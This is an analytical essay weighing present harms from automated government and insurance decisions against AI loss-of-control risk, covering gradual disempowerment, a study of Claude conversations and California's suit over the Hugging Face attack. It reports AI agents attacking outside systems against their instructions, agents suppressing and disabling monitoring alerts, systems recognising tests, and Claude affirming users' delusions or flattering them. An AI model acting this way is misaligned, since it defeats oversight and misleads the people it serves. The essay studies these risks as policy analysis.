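These cases can't show how often automated decisions go wrong, because inquiries study disasters, not systems that work. People make mistakes too, so a fair test would compare a system's errors with those of the staff it replaced. Michigan's 93% error rate is unacceptable by any standard, but a program that wrongly refused 3% of claims might be an improvement on the staff.

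The record provides even less evidence about far more capable systems. A better system might have prevented some of the harm, because a current language model can easily explain why averaging income fails for someone who worked half the year. But the Australian government already had lawyers and a compliance officer who could explain that, and their superiors didn't want to hear it.

When the government decided to stop Robodebt in November 2019, the software also did not try to keep itself running by hiding its work, copying itself to another computer or getting round the decision. Officials had been able to stop the scheme throughout, but they defended it for years instead. Robodebt therefore doesn't show what would happen if people tried to stop a system that could resist.

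## Are the two concerns rivals, or parts of one problem?

Australians could eventually stop Robodebt because their government had to answer to courts and voters. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, such pressure works partly because institutions need people, and it would weaken if AI did most of the work. If so, unaccountable decisions about benefits and insurance could be an early stage of losing control altogether.

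Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future even if AI improves steadily, no system ever seizes power, and each system does roughly what its owner asks. This would be a passive loss of control by humanity as a whole.

### How people could lose control without a takeover

The argument starts from the claim that economies and governments serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. People influence both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting products, and without trying, because neither can run without human work. A café sells coffee that its neighbours like because the neighbours have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their labour. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of national output, and consumer spending is about 70%.

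Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take those other tasks too. If AI could do almost any job better and more cheaply than people, a company that kept people in charge of buying and hiring would lose customers to one that didn't, so even managers who disliked the change would go along with it. The early signs might look good. In a simplified model their paper uses as an illustration, wages rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse before it has taken over every task.

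Governments need people too, to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. Even a dictator needs guards, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd. In some oil-rich states, the government needs its citizens less. It can use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and it has less reason to listen to everyone else. A government that got its revenue from taxes on AI companies and policed its streets with machines would be in a similar position.

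Fixing one of these problems could make another worse. If wages disappeared, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend for money on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that AI had made rich could also fund lobbying against limits on it.

In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may live more comfortably than ever but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to buy food because AI businesses can outbid them for land and energy.

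The incentives in this story are plausible, but there is no known case of a country that needs hardly any of its people. Most of the evidence is therefore analogy, and some analogies point the other way. Norway struck oil in 1969 and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before the money arrived. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, most of whom have parents and expect to grow old.

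### Would everyone lose power?

People would still own things after they stopped earning wages. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that income from AI would go to whoever owned the companies and computers, and that governments could tax it. Power would then end up with a few owners and officials. They would lose it too only if something else went wrong, most likely that the AI systems were misaligned. The essay's rough guess is that if alignment is solved, a world in which *all* humans lose power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

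The few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. If the answer was yes, they would have strong reason to make a deal with one another. And a gradual process leaves time to address problems as they appear.

Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite a strong starting position. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so the example is much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

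Good advice may not be enough either. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author imagined neighbouring states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make threats they couldn't withdraw. The co-author thinks everything depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, and is uncertain about the answer.

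A LessWrong commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* added that an assistant that simply follows people's preferences won't make them wiser. Someone who would rather not hear bad news could have an assistant that never mentions it. Another reader asked for one concrete story, plausible at every step, in which nobody ends up in charge, not even shareholders or dictators. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* attempts such a story, in which hundreds of companies compete to sell flattering assistants that play down the danger, and customers come to prefer them. The essay calls this story more convincing than its author expected, but the story still requires AI that is somewhat misaligned.

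In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects instead that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Every reaction in them makes matters worse, whereas real societies also push back. He also thinks that the expectation of superintelligence could cause upheaval before superintelligence arrives, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run on the bank.

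The lawsuits and resignations of autumn 2026 support him, because people are clearly resisting. But resistance works best while people have something to withhold. A strike hurts a company that needs its workers, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that this need will fade. People may well push back, but they may have to do it while companies still need them.

The objection about ownership is strong enough to make total disempowerment look much less likely than a world run by a few people, but that is little comfort to most of humanity. The widow with the damaged roof would hardly care whether she was refused by an AI system or by twelve shareholders she could never reach.

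### One kind of failure, several causes

Chin and colleagues offer a way to describe both concerns together. In their account, whether someone is in control depends on who is asking and at what level, so a company's directors can control a decision that its customers no longer control.

They also divide control into four parts. People have to be able to set and change their goals. They need a working loop in which they notice what is happening, decide what to do and do it. They need enough power and speed to deal with whatever gets in the way. The parts of their organisation have to pursue compatible goals.

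In both Robodebt and the Hugging Face attack, somebody noticed the trouble, but the people who could have stopped it decided to carry on. Better tools for noticing trouble would have done little good in either case without somebody willing to act.

The main danger from a superintelligence would be that people might notice exactly what was wrong and want to stop it, but be too slow or too weak to do so. A complaints procedure wouldn't help with that, so the two concerns share some causes but not all solutions.

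### What people hand over to chatbots

Some delegation begins when a person asks a chatbot what to say to his girlfriend. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful patterns of this kind in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the paper shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*. AI models rated and summarised the conversations to protect users' privacy.

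The researchers considered people disempowered to the extent that they held false beliefs, made value judgments that weren't really their own, or acted against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, since a sailor who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars may still get where she wants to go.

A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or what they do afterwards, so the models mostly rated whether a conversation could disempower the user, and checked separately for signs that it had.

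| What the models looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against his or her own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

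In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote messages to partners or family that users sent and immediately regretted. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

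Even a low rate produces many cases when a chatbot is widely used. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

The figures are rough. The model's rating fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. If the model wrongly reported distorted beliefs in one conversation in 2,000, those mistakes alone could account for the 0.048%. The true rates may also be higher, because most people who follow bad advice probably don't tell the chatbot how it went. The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately.

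Its most relevant finding for gradual disempowerment is that people liked these conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, but gave much lower ratings when they had acted against their values. This suggests that customers won't reliably punish a product that misleads them, because they may never notice.

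It provides much less evidence about institutions. A man who lets Claude write his break-up message can still vote, and his employer still needs him. Sharma and colleagues hypothesize a link, in which teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less and less, but their data can't test this.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

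Several of the critics think warnings about superintelligence draw attention away from harms that are already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with about 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits.

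The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't simply pick the results they liked. This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make people less worried about other things.

But reading a few headlines is not the same as living through years of coverage. Worry is also less scarce than money or time. A voter can worry about both superintelligence and unfair benefit decisions, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on one can't use that time for the other, and a foundation can't give the same money to both.

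To find out whether talk of catastrophe affects laws and budgets, researchers would need to track hearings, legislation and spending over several years and estimate what would have happened without it. The effect could even be positive, since a legislature frightened of superintelligence might create an inspection agency that later examines the software used to decide welfare benefits.

At least eight American states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot when California sued it over the July attack, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Public lawyers can evidently pursue both concerns in the same year. This is only a little evidence that the concerns aren't rivals, because nobody knows whether the lawyers would have done more about one without the other.

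### What each remedy would do

If money and time are limited, a measure that helps with both concerns has an obvious advantage.

| Remedy | Effect on loss of control | Effect on unaccountable decisions | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or slowdown | Delays the most dangerous systems | Almost none, because existing software stays in use | Some companies or countries don't take part |
| Outside evaluators | Can find dangerous behaviour before release | Can find a high error rate before an agency uses a system | The system recognises the test, or the company withholds the findings |
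| Audits | Can check whether staff act on alerts | Can find wrong decisions that nobody appealed | The auditor has no power to require changes |
| Liability | Makes carelessness expensive | Compensates victims | The harm is too large for anyone to pay for |
| Right to human review | Very little | Can get a wrong decision reversed | The reviewer lacks time, skill or authority |

A ban would do the most to address superintelligence, but it would do the least about cases like the widow's roof. Just before California sued, the campaign group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, arguing that the companies can't adequately control what they build. If a judge granted this, every insurer could still run its existing software. A slowdown would help indirectly if institutions used the time to adapt, but it wouldn't make them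 do so.

A right to human review, by contrast, would not have applied to the Hugging Face agents, because they didn't send anyone a decision to appeal. It might still help with gradual disempowerment, because it would keep people employed and practiced at making decisions.

Outside evaluators, audits and liability can all help with both concerns, though the same inspector may not be able to do both jobs, since someone who can tell whether an agent is hiding its plans may know nothing about storm damage. The two concerns can also conflict over openness. People refused a benefit need to know how the system reached its decision, while a developer may have good reason to keep the details of a dangerous ability secret. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing evidence from METR's report on its research.

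Kulveit and colleagues think most limits on AI's influence will be stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. If only some countries adopt strict limits, those countries may fall behind, and the strongest economies could end up being the ones where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues want better ways to measure how much influence people still have, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop people from losing influence.

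### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a useful test of whether ordinary accountability works for AI agents that act against their instructions. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out two legal claims by Attorney General Rob Bonta. One is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents into other organisations' systems. The other is that its conduct is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

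Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports. He does not allege that anyone at the company ordered the attack. Philosophers who deny the responsibility gap would argue the same way.

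OpenAI rejects the suit. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals.

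Pusateri is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations. But OpenAI can't defend itself by pointing to similar failures at other companies. Pusateri's reply is a better argument for industry-wide rules than for dropping the case. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

The financial penalties might be tiny. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 incidents OpenAI reported, each of the two named defendants would owe about $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted differently, for example by treating every misleading statement as a violation. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged misconduct, but it may be hard to show that a failed test produced any.

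A court order could matter much more. Engadget reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. People who fear superintelligence want much the same safeguards. A judge could require them before a worse incident, so ordinary law could prevent harm as well as punish it.

Accountability in this case also depends on what the company reveals. The count of more than 80 incidents comes from OpenAI. In October, Bonta notes, the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, so even OpenAI might not know about everything its agents do. If companies learn that reporting an incident leads to a lawsuit, they may stop looking for incidents. A legal duty to report incidents, with heavier penalties for hiding an incident than for the incident itself, would reduce that temptation.

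Other states are using some of the same law against present harms. Florida alleges that ChatGPT is both a defective product and a public nuisance, and that it exposes children to dangerous content and pushes users towards dependency, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. Courts in one state don't bind those in another, but lawyers in California and Florida would cite rulings from each other's courts. A decision about a chatbot's advice to teenagers could therefore help settle who is legally responsible for what a swarm of agents does.

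### How a ranking depends on assumptions

A simple sum shows why people who agree about the facts can still disagree about priorities. Suppose that unaccountable automated decisions harm 400,000 people every year, roughly as many as Robodebt harmed in total. That makes 4 million people in a decade. A catastrophe that affected all 8 billion people alive would harm the same number on average if its probability per decade were

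$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}=0.0005=0.05\%$$

or 1 in 2,000. The median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey had no deadline, but spread evenly over a century it would be about 0.5% a decade, ten times the break-even point. On this sum, someone who thought the experts had exaggerated several times over would still put the catastrophe first.

Other reasonable assumptions give very different answers.

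| Assumption | Break-even probability per decade |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.05% |
| Each present harm is a hundredth as bad for the person as the catastrophe would be | 0.0005% |
| Present harms spread to 40 million people a year | 5% |
| The measures available would prevent half of the present harm, but remove only 1% of the risk of catastrophe | 2.5% |

The last row may be the most important for a government. It compares what the money would achieve instead of how big the problems are:

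$$\frac{0.5\times 4{,}000{,}000}{0.01\times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000}=0.025=2.5\%$$

Regulators know how to check an automated benefits system against a sample of correct decisions, but nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Someone could therefore think catastrophe is the larger problem and still spend the next million pounds on checking benefits decisions.

The calculation also treats the two dangers as separate. If making institutions more accountable lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points a decade, that would be worth 800,000 people on top of the 4 million. The 0.01 figure is invented, but the true figure is above zero if unaccountable delegation makes a loss of control more likely.

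Critics object that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. A tenfold error can reverse the ranking, so a government that relied on these estimates would have priorities that depended on which expert it chose to believe.

The usual reply is that ignoring the danger also relies on a guess about probability, though an unstated one. A government that spends nothing on preventing a catastrophe is acting as if the probability, or the chance of reducing it, were too small to matter.

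That is correct, but the same argument works for warnings that have no evidence behind them. If a man claims that everyone will die unless the coastguard paints a certain lighthouse green, his warning also needs a probability of only 0.05% to outweigh 4 million present harms. Officials can fairly ignore him because nothing supports his claim. The case for taking AI more seriously has to come from evidence, such as agents that attacked a company against their instructions. That evidence makes the danger credible but doesn't establish how probable it is.

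If reasonable estimates range from 0.01% to 5% a decade, some fall below both break-even points (0.05% and 2.5%) and others above both, so under those assumptions the calculation doesn't show which concern should come first. A government can still start with measures that would be worthwhile at either end of the range. For example, it could require developers to report when agents get out of a test, and agencies to publish how often reviewers overturn their software's decisions.
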